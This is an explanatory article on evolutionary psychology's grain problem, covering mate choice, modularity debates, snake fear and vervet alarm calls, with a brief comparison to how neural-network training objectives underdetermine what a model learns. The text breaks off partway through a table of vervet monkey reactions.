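# The grain problem: how adaptive problems and training objectives can be described at many levels of generality

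## Adaptive problems, training objectives and the grain of a description

The grain problem is an objection to how evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of natural selection, infer its mechanisms. They start from the problems that human ancestors faced and work out what mechanisms the mind should contain. The objection is that any such problem can be described coarsely or finely, that these descriptions predict different mechanisms, and that nothing in the ancestral environment determines which is right. The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths named the objection in 1999. A similar question arises in machine learning, where engineers train a model to improve a score and then want to know what task it has learned.

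A crab's shell protects it from some predators that cut with pincers and others that crush. In *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, Wheeler and Atkinson asked whether the shell is a specialised defence or a general-purpose one. It is general-purpose if each method of attack counts as a separate problem, but specialised if all the attacks together count as one. They found no reason to prefer either description. This hardly matters for a shell, which can be examined directly. Mental mechanisms are harder to inspect, so a psychologist who predicts them from an adaptive problem relies much more on how the problem is worded.

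### From adaptive problems to mental mechanisms

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in some trait, their offspring inherit the difference, and the trait affects how many offspring they leave. Suppose some bears in a cold climate have thicker fur than others. If the thick-furred bears survive the winter more often, later generations will contain more of them, and the process repeats with each new variation. Biologists call a trait that spread in this way an adaptation. An adaptation may no longer help those who have it. A taste for fatty food may have helped people when such food was scarce, but it harms people who can easily get plenty of it.

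An adaptive problem is a recurring condition in ancestral environments that affected reproductive success and so could select for traits that dealt with it. *Evolutionary Psychology's Grain Problem and the Cognitive Neuroscience of Reasoning* (Atkinson and Wheeler, 2003) uses the term in this sense and equates adaptive problems with selection pressures. An adaptive problem has no wording until someone describes it. If cold killed thin-furred bears, a biologist might describe the problem as "keep warm", "keep warm in winter" or "keep warm in wet snow".

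Evolutionary psychologists explain the human mind mainly by conditions in the Pleistocene, roughly 1.8 million to 10,000 years ago, when human ancestors lived in small bands of hunter-gatherers. They call the relevant conditions the environment of evolutionary adaptedness. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, who founded the research programme, define this environment as a statistical composite of the ancestral conditions that bore on a given adaptation, weighted by how often they occurred and how much they affected reproduction. Language and infant attachment can therefore have different environments of evolutionary adaptedness.

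Forward adaptive reasoning means inferring what mechanisms a mind should contain from a prior account of the problems it evolved to solve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* describes Tooby and Cosmides's six steps for doing this. The researcher models an ancestral problem, works out how it would have appeared in ancestral conditions, and lists the information-processing tasks needed to solve it. The researcher then uses that list to form hypotheses about mental mechanisms, rules out explanations that do not involve selection, and tests whether living people have the mechanisms.

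In 1992, Irwin Silverman and Marion Eals reasoned that women should have a good memory for the locations of things because ancestral women gathered plants and had to remember where many of them grew. They tested people's recall of items in a complex array and of objects in a room. Women recalled more objects than men and placed them more accurately. The result fits the prediction, but the prediction depended on the grain at which Silverman and Eals described the problem. If they had described it as remembering edible plants, they would have expected a better memory for plants in particular, and a room full of ordinary objects would not have been a suitable test.

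The order of the steps also matters, because if a psychologist can identify the problem only by first looking at the trait, the trait becomes part of its own explanation. Atkinson and Wheeler's "independence criterion" requires that an adaptive problem be specified without appeal to the trait it is meant to explain, though they doubt that Darwinian explanation strictly needs this. Interest in reasoning from problems extends beyond this programme. In *On the Problems Solved by Cognitive Processes*, Smaldino, Pietraszewski and Wertz (2023) argued that cognitive scientists have focused too narrowly on how minds acquire data and extract patterns, and should also study the problems that cognition solves.

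### Many problems, many modules

The best-known product of forward adaptive reasoning is the claim that the mind consists largely, perhaps entirely, of innate mechanisms that each serve one domain. Samuels (1998) states this general claim in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*. In Buller's (2005) account of the idea, these mechanisms are modules, or special-purpose "minicomputers", that each evolved to solve one problem of survival or reproduction. Tooby and Cosmides expect hundreds or thousands of them.

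According to Griffiths in *Evo-Devo Meets the Mind*, a module in this sense must have a restricted subject matter and its own way of processing it. It need not occupy its own region of the brain. Griffiths gives the example of a company with two identical mail servers, one for sales and one for accounts. Either server can fail without the other, but both run the same software, so an evolutionary psychologist would not count the mental equivalent as two modules. Evolutionary psychologists expect separate modules because selection could tune each one to its own problem, and identical machinery shows no such tuning.

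Tooby and Cosmides defend the claim partly by arguing that success means different things in different domains. A woman who used her food preferences to choose a partner would, they write, choose "a very strange mate indeed". They also argue that nobody can learn within a lifetime which choices lead to more descendants, because the results appear generations later, and that a mechanism with no built-in guidance would face too many options to search in time. Samuels replies that these arguments don't favour specialised mechanisms over what he calls the Library Model of Cognition, in which a few general mechanisms draw on innate bodies of information about mates, food and so on. Advocates of modularity have since accepted that some fairly general mechanisms probably exist, provided that specialised ones work alongside them.

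The dispute assumes that people can count adaptive problems. On Atkinson and Wheeler's account, a mechanism is as specialised as it can be when it serves exactly one adaptive problem, and as general as it can be when it helps with any of them. But the number of problems depends on the grain of the description, which is how coarsely or finely it divides up a problem or the mechanism that solves it. The number of modules that the argument predicts therefore depends on grain too. Cosmides and Tooby's own examples of ancestral problems include acquiring language, which covers sounds, words, grammar and conversation, and hitting game animals with projectiles, which is a single skill. If each item on the list corresponds to one module, the prediction depends a good deal on how the list is worded.

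### What a training objective is

Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks. A network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which set the strengths of the connections between simple units. The parameters start random, and training adjusts them to improve a quantity called the training objective. This may be a loss, which measures error and should go down, or a reward, which scores the system's actions and should go up. In a language model's first stage of training, the objective is to predict the next piece of text accurately.

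The usual procedure is gradient descent. At each step a computer works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. It then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

new value = old value − (step size × slope of the loss)

Suppose a toy model has one parameter, *w*, and a loss of (*w* − 3)². If *w* starts at 0, the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. With a step size of 0.1, *w* moves to 0.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step takes *w* to 1.08 and the loss to about 3.69. Each step uses only the slope at the current value of *w*, but repeated steps bring *w* closer to 3. Training a large model applies the same procedure to billions of parameters. In the common version, stochastic gradient descent, the computer estimates the slopes from a small random sample of the data at each step.

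Training resembles natural selection in a limited way. In both, small changes accumulate because of their effect on some quantity, and they produce complicated machinery that nobody designed piece by piece. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, the computer scientist Naomi Saphra argues that researchers should therefore study a model's training as biologists study an organism's ancestry. Her example is networks that classify images, in which some units respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. The networks performed better when researchers prevented these units from forming during training. A feature can be left over from an early stage of training, as an organ can be left over from an earlier way of life, so its presence is weak evidence that the task required it.

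Evolution and training differ at least as much as they resemble each other. Mutations arise regardless of whether they will help, while gradient descent calculates which way to change the model's parameters. Selection acts on a population whose members reproduce, but ordinary training alters a single model. An engineer also writes the objective down in advance, whereas a biologist has to reconstruct past selection pressures from fossils and living species, partly by guesswork.

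The grain problem remains even when the training objective is written down, because the objective specifies how to score an answer but not how to describe the task. Suppose a model is trained on sums with two-digit numbers until it makes no mistakes. It may have learned to add two-digit numbers, or to add numbers of any length. Both descriptions fit every training example, so either solution would earn a perfect score, though a test on three-digit numbers would distinguish them. Which solution the model learns depends partly on its inductive bias, a learner's tendency to settle on one solution rather than another when both fit the training data.

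### Three ways in which descriptions multiply

The complaint that a problem has too many descriptions can mean different things. One description can be a more specific version of another, as "find a healthy mate" is of "find a mate". Descriptions can also refer to different steps in a causal chain, such as detecting movement, catching food and surviving. Or they can name different properties that always occurred together, as being a fly and being a small, dark, moving thing did for frogs.

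In 1992, Margie Profet proposed that the nausea and food aversions of early pregnancy are an adaptation that protects the embryo from toxins in natural foods when it is most vulnerable. One could describe the adaptive problem as protecting the embryo from harm, from toxins in food, or from toxins in plants, with each description narrower than the one before. These descriptions predict mechanisms of different scope. A mechanism that protects only against plant toxins would ignore spoiled meat, while one that protects against harm in general would also respond to dangers unrelated to eating.

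When a bitter taste causes nausea, a pregnant woman stops eating, less of the toxin reaches the embryo, and the child is more likely to live. "Detect bitterness", "avoid toxins" and "bear a healthy child" name stages in this sequence. All three descriptions can be true of the same mechanism, and preferring one does not change how many mechanisms to expect. Goode and Griffiths (1995), in *The misuse of Sober's selection for/selection of distinction*, complained that philosophers present complementary descriptions of a function as though they excluded each other.

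Suppose that the bitter foods in ancestral environments were nearly always the poisonous ones. Avoiding one then usually meant avoiding the other, although neither task is part of the other. The two descriptions differ only in unusual cases, such as a bitter food that is harmless. The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced a distinction for such cases, which Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, explains with Sober's example of a child's toy. Balls of three sizes sit above layers of holes, and when a child shakes the toy, only the smallest reach the bottom. All the smallest balls happen to be red. There has been selection *of* red balls, but selection *for* small ones, because their size, not their colour, caused them to fall through. The distinction is harder to draw in nature, since the competing properties may be links in the same causal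 chain.

Strictly speaking, the grain problem is the first of these, the nesting of descriptions. Writers often conflate it with the other two, which is easy to do when one example can show all three. The cases that follow differ in which of the three they involve, and each requires different evidence. To choose between nested descriptions, a researcher needs to know how far a mechanism's competence extends and whether its parts can fail or change separately. To distinguish between properties that always occurred together, a researcher needs a test in which they occur separately. If the descriptions refer to different stages of a causal chain, there may be no need to choose between them.

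The traits that are supposed to solve adaptive problems are nested too. A toe is part of a foot, which is part of a leg, and brain systems likewise contain smaller systems. A researcher who starts from the organism therefore still has to choose a grain. Atkinson and Wheeler call the combined difficulty of choosing a grain for both problems and traits the two-dimensional grain problem.

Grain is different from David Marr's levels of analysis. In 1982 Marr, a vision scientist, separated three questions about a system: what it computes and why, what procedure it follows, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, pointed out that a system can have many levels of organisation and that Marr's three questions arise at each, so the answer to any of them can be coarse or fine.

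Franks (2005), in *The role of 'the environment' in cognitive and evolutionary psychology*, divides the problems slightly differently, into a disjunction problem, a grain problem and an environment problem. The disjunction problem is close to the case of properties that occurred together. Philosophers call it "disjunction" because a frog that snaps at flies and at pellets might be detecting flies, or might be detecting flies-or-pellets. The environment problem is how to specify the ancestral surroundings. Franks traces all three to a mismatch between how evolutionary theory and cognitive psychology characterise "the environment", and ranks them by how much one would need to know about ancestral conditions to solve them, from the disjunction problem (least) through the grain problem to the environment problem (most). The order is plausible. To separate flies from dark specks, one mainly has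 to know what the specks usually were. To decide whether choosing a mate was one problem or several, one would want to know at least whether health, age and status varied independently among the available partners, and whether choosing well on one helped with the others.

Franks doubts that researchers will find such information, because each ancestral environment followed an earlier one and the search may have no principled stopping point. Evolutionary psychologists would then have to solve problems that seem insoluble or give up detailed evolutionary constraints on theories of the mind. Atkinson and Wheeler are more optimistic, and think researchers can manage the grain problem by working both from problems to mechanisms and from mechanisms to problems.

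Trained models are a more favourable case on this point. Their counterpart to the ancestral environment is a dataset, which its owners can keep, inspect and alter before they train another model. Saphra notes that outside researchers rarely see intermediate stages of a large model's training, or more than one run of it, so in practice the advantage often belongs to the companies that train the models. Even a complete record doesn't settle how generally to describe what a model was trained to do, because every two-digit sum in a dataset is also an example of addition.

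## Choosing a mate: the original objection

*The Adapted Mind*, a 1992 collection of essays, presented the human mind as a set of special-purpose mechanisms. Some of its contributors proposed that evolved rules of sexual attraction lead men to prefer signs of youth and women to prefer signs of high status. Sterelny reviewed the book in *Biology and Philosophy* in 1995, under the same title, and asked whether choosing a mate is one problem or many. He listed four questions that might each be a separate problem: when to be unfaithful, when to leave a partner, when to help brothers and sisters find partners, and when and how to punish infidelity. He suspected that the answer depends on the organism. If a single device guides behaviour on all these matters, they are one problem, and otherwise they are several.

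Four years later, Sterelny and Griffiths repeated the argument almost word for word in *Sex and Death*, an introduction to the philosophy of biology. They dropped the "I suspect" and called it evolutionary psychology's "grain problem". Neither text opposes the whole programme. Sterelny thought modular accounts of the mind more plausible than their rivals, and Sterelny and Griffiths agreed that researchers should look for the effects of selection on mental mechanisms rather than on particular behaviours. They objected to finding those mechanisms by first listing the adaptive problems.

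Sterelny and Griffiths had already found a grain problem in anthropology, which is why they said that evolutionary psychology has its "own". In some societies men support their sisters' children instead of their wives' children. The biologist Richard Alexander explained this as a way for men to help their relatives when they can't be sure who their own children are. The philosopher Philip Kitcher replied that such a system should collapse, because a woman could offer the richest man guaranteed fidelity in return for his support, and he would gain by accepting. The next richest man would then get the same offer. Sterelny and Griffiths found this unrealistic, since the rest of the society would probably punish anyone who tried it. They concluded that Alexander had explained a social institution as though it were each man's reproductive strategy. They thought that looking at how the society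 works could reveal the right grain in that case. Mate choice is harder, because it's unclear what one would look at to find the right grain.

### One mechanism, three or five

The four questions in Sterelny's review are decisions that people face at different points in a relationship. Atkinson and Wheeler divided mate choice differently, by what makes a partner worth choosing, and their version has layers:

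- Choosing a mate
  - choosing someone of the opposite sex
  - choosing someone with good reproductive prospects
    - someone young
    - someone healthy
    - someone of high status
  - choosing someone who shows signs of being a good parent

If selection built one mechanism for each problem, and mate choice is a single problem, then there should be one mechanism for mate choice. An injury to that mechanism would impair a person's judgment of partners in every respect but leave their judgment of food or danger intact.

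The middle layer predicts three mechanisms. Someone could then stop caring whether a partner would make a good parent but still respond normally to signs of reproductive prospects. Responses to youth, health and status should fail together, because a single mechanism handles them.

At the finest grain, reproductive prospects split into three problems, which makes five mechanisms in all. A person might stop caring about a partner's age but still find signs of illness off-putting. The list could easily be longer, which would raise the count. The count could also fall below one per activity. Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023) ask in *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?* whether finding a mate and avoiding predators are separate problems or just two instances of maximising fitness.

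Everyone in this dispute, whether they expect one mechanism, three or five, can agree that ancestral humans who chose infertile or neglectful partners left fewer surviving children. More evidence about ancestral life would show how much each kind of bad choice reduced the number of surviving children, but it wouldn't by itself show how many adaptive problems there were.

The divisions in the tree are also less clear than they look. Youth is more a sign of reproductive prospects than a part of them, since a younger woman has more fertile years ahead. "Choose someone young" and "choose someone fertile" may therefore describe the cue and the outcome of a single mechanism, in which case both descriptions can be correct. A partner's status may help mainly by providing food and protection for children, which would move it to the parenting branch.

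Some of the abilities at the bottom of the tree also serve other purposes. People judge age and status in many kinds of social dealings, and Sterelny and Griffiths know of no evidence that these judgments ever conflict with the ones people make about possible mates. If general abilities produce both kinds of judgment, a mate-choice mechanism only has to direct attraction towards people who are young or of high status. Sterelny and Griffiths see no need for specialised machinery to apply such a simple rule. Their argument counts against a separate age-judging mechanism for mating, but it is not conclusive, because they cite no experiment that looked for a conflict between the two kinds of judgment.

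Incest avoidance is evidence for a finer division. Sterelny accepts that it looks like a specialised mechanism, because growing up together is enough to prevent attraction, regardless of what the two people know or believe. Nettle and Scott-Phillips report considerable evidence for this tendency from different cultures. Sterelny thinks jealousy and men's responses to doubtful paternity are different. One of the essays he reviewed reported that men who had lived with their stepchildren from birth were, if anything, more hostile to them than men who had joined the family later. Living with a child from the start evidently did not make a stepfather treat it as his own, even though the same kind of early contact prevents attraction between siblings. So one part of mate choice may have its own mechanism while other parts share theirs, and researchers learned this from how people respond, not from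 a description of the problem.

### Which explains which

Sterelny and Griffiths reverse part of the usual explanation, in which the problem comes first and selection produces a device to solve it. In their view, mate choice is a single problem if and only if a single device guides behaviour on all its aspects, and people think of it as one problem because that device exists.

Suppose two species evolved in identical conditions. One has a single device that assesses everything about a possible partner. The other has one device that responds to health and another that responds to signs of good parenting. In both species, individuals who chose badly left fewer offspring, and for the same reasons. Sterelny and Griffiths's rule implies that the first species faced one problem and the second faced two, even though their surroundings were the same.

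This is a strong argument about counting, but it doesn't show that the environment had no role in producing the devices. In both species, individuals that chose diseased partners left fewer offspring, which could explain why a preference for healthy partners spread in both. The shared environment doesn't explain why that preference is part of a larger device in one species and a separate device in the other.

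If a third species used one all-purpose learning device to find food, choose mates and escape predators, the rule would make these a single problem. The device would then serve exactly one problem, which would make it as specialised as a mechanism can be on Atkinson and Wheeler's definition. If devices determine the number of problems, nobody can use that number to decide whether a mind is specialised or general.

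### Whether a known mechanism can fix the grain

Atkinson and Wheeler noticed that Sterelny and Griffiths's short passage could support two incompatible arguments, which differ on whether Darwinian explanations must meet the independence criterion.

Suppose evolutionary psychologists must specify an adaptive problem without referring to the trait it is meant to explain. Sterelny and Griffiths offer only one principled way to choose a grain, which is to find the device and then see which tasks it handles. But that uses the trait to specify the problem. Evolutionary psychologists would then have to either choose a grain arbitrarily or explain the trait by a problem they had defined in terms of it. The grain problem would then be fatal even if the mind were full of specialised devices.

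If Darwinian explanation can do without the criterion, researchers can legitimately choose the grain by finding the device first. This solves the grain problem wherever they can find such a device. Sterelny and Griffiths would then need a further argument that such devices don't exist or are rare.

Atkinson and Wheeler admit that the text doesn't settle which argument Sterelny and Griffiths intended. They prefer the version without the criterion, partly because Sterelny and Griffiths immediately go on to attack the modular theory of mind, as one would expect if their argument depended on that attack. Their main reason is that Sterelny and Griffiths describe social evolution as a process in which adaptations change the problems they respond to. In such a process, the problem can't be specified independently of the trait, yet Sterelny and Griffiths never suggest that the process is any less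 Darwinian. If their account doesn't have to meet the criterion, the accounts evolutionary psychologists give don't have to meet it either.

That conclusion seems right, though a more direct argument supports it. A biologist may notice a bear's thick fur before thinking about cold, then measure winter temperatures and check whether thin-furred bears die more often. The fur prompted the question but isn't part of the evidence that cold kills. In the same way, a psychologist who finds that people avoid diseased partners can then ask, without circular reasoning, whether disease reduced fertility or spread to children.

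The circularity returns when a psychologist tries to explain how many mechanisms people have. No measurement of disease and neglect in ancestral camps would show whether avoiding sick partners and avoiding neglectful ones were one problem or two. A psychologist who counts two problems because people have two mechanisms can't then use that count to explain why they have two.

Dropping the criterion also has a drawback that is easy to miss in Atkinson and Wheeler's argument. Forward adaptive reasoning was attractive because it would let psychologists work out what to look for before anyone had found it. If they must find the device first, evolutionary theory can still help explain its features, but it can't have predicted its boundaries. And they may not be able to tell where one device ends and another begins, since brain systems nest inside one another just as problems do.

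### Are there such devices?

Without the independence criterion, much depends on whether people have specialised devices for mate choice. One contributor to *The Adapted Mind* argued that they must, because good food and good mates have different qualities, a reason Tooby and Cosmides also give. Sterelny answered that by the same reasoning people would have separate mechanisms for judging cricket and rugby. The reply is fair, because people apply different standards in different activities, and most of those standards can't have their own evolved mechanisms.

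Sterelny and Griffiths add that skill at a task also doesn't show that we have a mechanism that evolved for it. People become fluent at chess, bridge and driving, which are too recent for evolution to have produced mechanisms for them. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition*, a 2006 defence of the modular view, answer that such skills may draw on mechanisms that evolved for something else. Driving might use a system for avoiding collisions, and chess one for dealing with rivals. This is plausible, but it weakens the inference from problems to mechanisms. Several older mechanisms may carry out what looks like the single task of driving, and a list of the problems drivers face would not reveal what those mechanisms evolved to do.

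Judging whether a partner is faithful raises a different difficulty, because almost anything a person knows might matter, such as an unexplained absence or a friend's odd remark. Sterelny and Griffiths doubt that a module could do this, because they use the word as the philosopher Jerry Fodor did in 1983, for a device that works automatically and has no access to most of what the person knows. Barrett and Kurzban reject that definition and call any mechanism that is specialised for a function a module. They point out that an internet search engine is specialised although it has access to the whole internet. A mechanism for judging faithfulness could likewise draw on all of a person's memories and process them in a specialised way.

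On this point, the two sides are largely discussing different mechanisms. Sterelny and Griffiths have a good case against a jealousy module that can use only a few fixed cues. Their argument is much weaker against a specialised mechanism that can use a wide range of information, but such a mechanism is also harder to distinguish from general reasoning about partners.

### Rivals that adapt

Courtship involves other people whose interests may conflict with one's own, and they evolve too. In Sterelny's example, if men evolved to detect when women were ovulating, women might evolve to conceal it, and men would then face a different task. Likewise, as people became better at detecting cheats, cheats would evolve more convincing imitations of an honest face. Biologists call this an arms race. Sterelny and Griffiths argue that in domains like these, no problem stays the same long enough for selection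 to solve it. A method that first identifies the problem and then looks for its solution therefore misrepresents how social traits evolve.

They add that hardwired mechanisms are especially vulnerable when other people benefit from deceiving them. Language is a misleading model here, although evolutionary psychologists often use it as one. Speaker and listener both gain when the listener understands, so nobody has much reason to sabotage a child's language learning. But a rival who learned how a mechanism for sharing resources worked could manipulate it to get a larger share.

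Such conflicts need not end with one best design. Sterelny draws on the economist Robert Frank's theory that emotions make promises and threats believable. A person who is visibly in love is less likely to leave when someone better comes along, and a partner can rely on that. This gives others a reason to fake the emotion. While fakers are rare, they gain a lot, because they nearly always meet sincere people, who have little reason to be on guard. As fakers become common, they gain less, because they meet one another more often and guarding against them becomes worthwhile. Sterelny expects both types to survive. If they do, there is no single human solution to the problem of commitment.

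The arms-race argument would matter even if everyone agreed how to count adaptive problems, so it is a separate objection from the grain problem. But its strength depends on grain, because a problem changes more when it is described finely. "See through this year's false signs of devotion" describes a problem that keeps changing, while "tell whether a partner is likely to leave" may describe one that has lasted as long as people have formed couples.

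An arms race therefore counts most against mechanisms that rely on fixed signs. A mechanism could be specialised for judging commitment and still learn which signs are reliable. Barrett and Kurzban answer critics who think that modules can't handle novelty with a similar example, the part of the immune system that fights infections new to the species. Each of its cells recognises one specific molecular shape, but together they cover so many shapes that some will fit a new germ. The example also counters the arms-race argument, because the immune system is specialised even though germs evolve to escape it.

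### How evolutionary psychologists defend the method

Nettle and Scott-Phillips acknowledge the grain problem and explain that Cosmides and Tooby dealt with it in practice by using divisions biologists had already made. By the 1980s biologists had divided the general problem of surviving and reproducing into parts that they could study fairly independently. They had separate theories of how parents invest in offspring, how unrelated individuals cooperate, and how animals trade off the risk of starving against the risk of being eaten. Cosmides and Tooby assumed that each of these theories would correspond to its own mental mechanisms. The theory of cooperation, for example, led them to look for mechanisms that recognise exchange partners, weigh costs and benefits, and detect cheating.

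Nettle and Scott-Phillips call this assumption a "gambit" and say nothing guarantees that biologists have divided up the problem of fitness the way selection divided up the mind. But the assumption gave researchers a starting point that was "not totally arbitrary", and they could revise it, in general or for a particular case, if it produced no new insights.

This is a reasonable way to start research, but it helps less with the mate-choice tree. Parental investment theory links choosing a partner with caring for children, since the sex that invests more in each child has more to lose from a bad choice. The theory could be taken to predict a single mechanism for mating and parenting together, one for each, or several for each. Nettle and Scott-Phillips themselves list mate choice as needing at least one mechanism, which is consistent with every count in the tree.

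Barrett and Kurzban put more weight on testing. They argue that psychologists should ask what kinds of information a mechanism takes in and what it does with them. A hypothesis about what the mechanism evolved to do suggests which inputs should matter, and experiments can show whether they do. If a mechanism evolved to assess a partner's health, for example, signs of illness should affect attraction. This is a good answer to the charge that evolutionary psychologists tell untestable stories.

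Testing whether signs of illness affect attraction doesn't answer the grain problem, because all three layers of the tree predict that they do. A positive result would support the idea that health matters in choosing a mate, but it couldn't show whether people have one mechanism or five. This may not trouble Barrett and Kurzban, who think it is more useful to ask how a system processes information than whether it is a module, and who hold that living things are modular at every level of organisation. On that view, a mate-choice mechanism could contain a health mechanism, and both would be modules. This is a sensible way to live with the grain problem, but it requires giving up the idea that there is one correct number of modules, and with it Tooby and Cosmides's figure of hundreds or thousands.

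Al-Shawaf (2024) defends the approach by arguing that combining evolutionary theory with the study of information processing can make sense of behaviour that at first seems incomprehensible. That may well be true, and it doesn't require anyone to count adaptive problems beforehand. But this defence applies to evolutionary explanations of behaviour already observed, whereas the grain problem mainly makes it hard to predict mechanisms that nobody has found yet.

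Some evolutionary psychologists have gone further and claimed that a massively modular mind follows logically from Darwin's theory. Dickins (2003), in *What can evolutionary psychology tell us about cognitive architecture?*, traced an earlier version of this claim to three questionable assumptions, one of which is that adaptive behaviour must be under fairly direct cognitive control. Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, rejects the claim by comparing it with something that does follow from the theory. The Price equation describes how selection changes the average value of a trait. In a simple form it is:

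change in average trait = covariance of fitness and trait ÷ average fitness

The covariance measures how far individuals with more of the trait also have more offspring. Suppose half the women in a group choose healthy partners and have three children each, while the other half do not and have one each. The trait is 1 for women who choose healthy partners and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.5. Average fitness is 2 and the covariance is 0.5. If daughters choose as their mothers did, the trait's average rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25, and three-quarters of the next generation will choose healthy partners.

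Biologists can use this equation and a few further assumptions to derive results about when selection favours helping relatives. As Egeland points out, they can't derive the claim that minds consist of specialised mechanisms. The example also shows that the equation does little to settle how generally to describe a trait. If the women who chose healthy partners also chose good fathers, biologists could score the trait as "chooses healthy partners", "chooses good fathers" or simply "chooses well", and every number would stay the same.

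Egeland concludes that evolutionary psychology doesn't depend on massive modularity, and that only evidence can show how specialised mental mechanisms are. For example, researchers can test whether people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, as those who believe in a general intelligence expect. For mate choice, it would be useful to know whether responses to age, health, status and parenting vary independently from person to person, and whether injury or illness can remove one response and spare the rest. Those are facts about the organism, and Griffiths later argued that how an organism develops helps determine what counts as a separate problem for it.

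## Fearing a predator: how the organism sets the grain

Griffiths made that argument in 2001 and illustrated it with fear. Cosmides and Tooby had often used predators as an example of a recurring danger that would shape a distinct emotion. Griffiths pointed out that one could also describe the problem more coarsely, as responding to danger, or more finely, as the separate problems of responding to snakes and responding to big cats.

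If the problem is danger in general, people should have one mechanism that reacts in the same way to a snake, a cliff edge or an armed stranger. An injury that weakened one of these reactions would weaken them all. If the problem is predators, the mechanism should cover animals that hunt people, and fear of heights should depend on a different mechanism. If snakes and big cats are separate problems, each should have its own mechanism and cues, and someone could lose all fear of snakes but still fear lions.

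Griffiths thought that different parts of human fear need different descriptions. The output side is coarse-grained, because people react to all kinds of danger in much the same way. The input side, which picks out what is dangerous, is partly fine-grained, since people respond readily to crude snake-like shapes. It also depends heavily on learning, because very few things frighten people who have had no relevant experience.

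### Seeing snakes and fearing them

Psychologists often test snake detection by timing how quickly people find a snake among other pictures, which in many experiments show flowers or mushrooms. Coelho, Suttiwan and colleagues (2019), in *Are Humans Prepared to Detect, Fear, and Avoid Snakes?*, objected that people notice animals faster than plants anyway. They also cited an experiment in which guns caught people's attention faster than snakes did. Guns are too recent for people to have evolved a detector for them, so noticing something quickly doesn't by itself show that people evolved a detector for it.

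Snakes still stand out when compared with other animals. *Are vipers prototypic fear-evoking snakes?*, a study of Somalis and Czechs, describes earlier work in which children aged three to five found snakes quickly even among caterpillars, which have a similar shape. Babies of seven to ten months showed stronger activity at the back of the brain when they saw snakes than frogs or caterpillars. Soares, Lindström and colleagues (2014), in *The Hidden Snake in the Grass*, compared snakes with spiders because many people fear both, and found that people detected snakes better in difficult viewing conditions. The results from babies are the most useful, since babies have had little chance to learn about snakes.

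Noticing a snake is different from fearing it. The textbook chapter *Fear, Anxiety, and Stress* describes an experiment in which Thrasher and LoBue showed babies films of snakes and elephants and measured the babies' startle responses. The babies startled sooner during the snake films but not more strongly, which suggests that they noticed the snakes faster but were no more afraid of them than of the elephants.

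Experiments on learning support the same conclusion. The psychologist Martin Seligman proposed that people learn to fear ancestral dangers quickly and lose those fears slowly. To test this, researchers typically pair a picture with a mild electric shock until the picture alone makes people sweat, then show it without the shock until the reaction fades. According to *Attention to snakes not fear of snakes* (2020), researchers have rarely found faster learning for snakes and similar threats. Early experiments suggested that these fears fade more slowly, but a systematic review found that most of the positive results came from one laboratory and that a large majority of all the studies found no difference.

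Biondi, Gomes and colleagues make a similar distinction in their 2024 review, *Twenty Years After “The Malicious Serpent”*. They conclude that primates give privileged visual attention to snakes, especially to long, curved shapes, but that fear may arise from later processing in the cortex. This supports Griffiths's view that the input side is partly fine-grained and partly learned, though it places the fine-grained part earlier than he did. People seem especially ready to see snakes, but they seem to learn that snakes are dangerous in the same way they learn it about anything else.

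Coelho and colleagues doubt that detecting snakes quickly helped much. Snake strikes usually take less than a tenth of a second, while people need about four-tenths of a second just to press a key when they see a picture of a snake, so nobody can dodge a strike that fast. But someone who notices a snake from several steps away doesn't have to dodge, and Coelho and colleagues accept that detection could help beyond about 60 centimetres. Their better evidence is that observers with more than twenty years' experience missed over three-quarters of the snakes around them in open country, so any advantage people have is modest.

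On the output side, Štolhoferová, Hladíková and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats*, measured sweating in 119 adults through changes in the skin's electrical resistance. Each person saw 28 pictures of one kind of threat (venomous snakes, heights, airborne disease or firearms) alternating with pictures of leaves. People reacted more often to all four kinds of threat than to leaves. They reacted most often to heights, then to snakes, firearms and disease, and most strongly to heights and snakes.

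That is roughly what one would expect if a single reaction varied in strength. But sweating shows only how aroused people are, not whether they are about to freeze, step back or take cover. Human fear could be coarse in arousal and much finer in action, in which case we would also need to specify a grain for "the output side".

### One alarm or several

Griffiths contrasted people with the many animals that respond differently to predators in the air and predators on the ground. The best-known example is the vervet, an African monkey that gives different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recordings of these calls to wild vervets in Kenya when no predator was present. In *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls* (1980), they reported that the monkeys ran into trees when they heard the leopard call, looked up at the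 eagle call and looked down at the snake call.

Adult vervets give alarm calls mainly for leopards, martial eagles and pythons. Infants are less selective, and use the leopard alarm for a range of mammals, the eagle alarm for many kinds of birds, and the snake alarm for things that look like snakes. They already distinguish the three classes, and learn from experience what belongs in each. Coelho and colleagues see some merit in an old hypothesis that prey animals start with a general image of a predator and learn which cues are harmless. Vervet calling fits this hypothesis. On Griffiths's account, human fear mostly develops in the other direction, from very few triggers to many.

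*Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now* (Fischer, 2020) describes an experiment with green monkeys, a West African species closely related to vervets. The monkeys largely ignored a model eagle perched in a tree, but when researchers flew a drone over them, some ran for cover, and their calls closely resembled the eagle alarms of vervets. "Responding to threats overhead" therefore seems to describe what these monkeys inherited better than the narrower "responding to eagles." The comparison isn't perfect, since a perched eagle may be less dangerous than a flying one.

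The Kenyan results look less tidy beside later work in South Africa. Ducheminsky (2013), in *Alarm calls of vervet monkeys*, played aerial and ground alarms to two larger troops and recorded 154 first reactions:

| First reaction | Number |
|---|---|
| Looked towards the loudspeaker | 94 |
| Took evasive action that suited the predator | 22 |
| Took evasive action that did not suit it | 18 |
| Showed no visible reaction | 20 |

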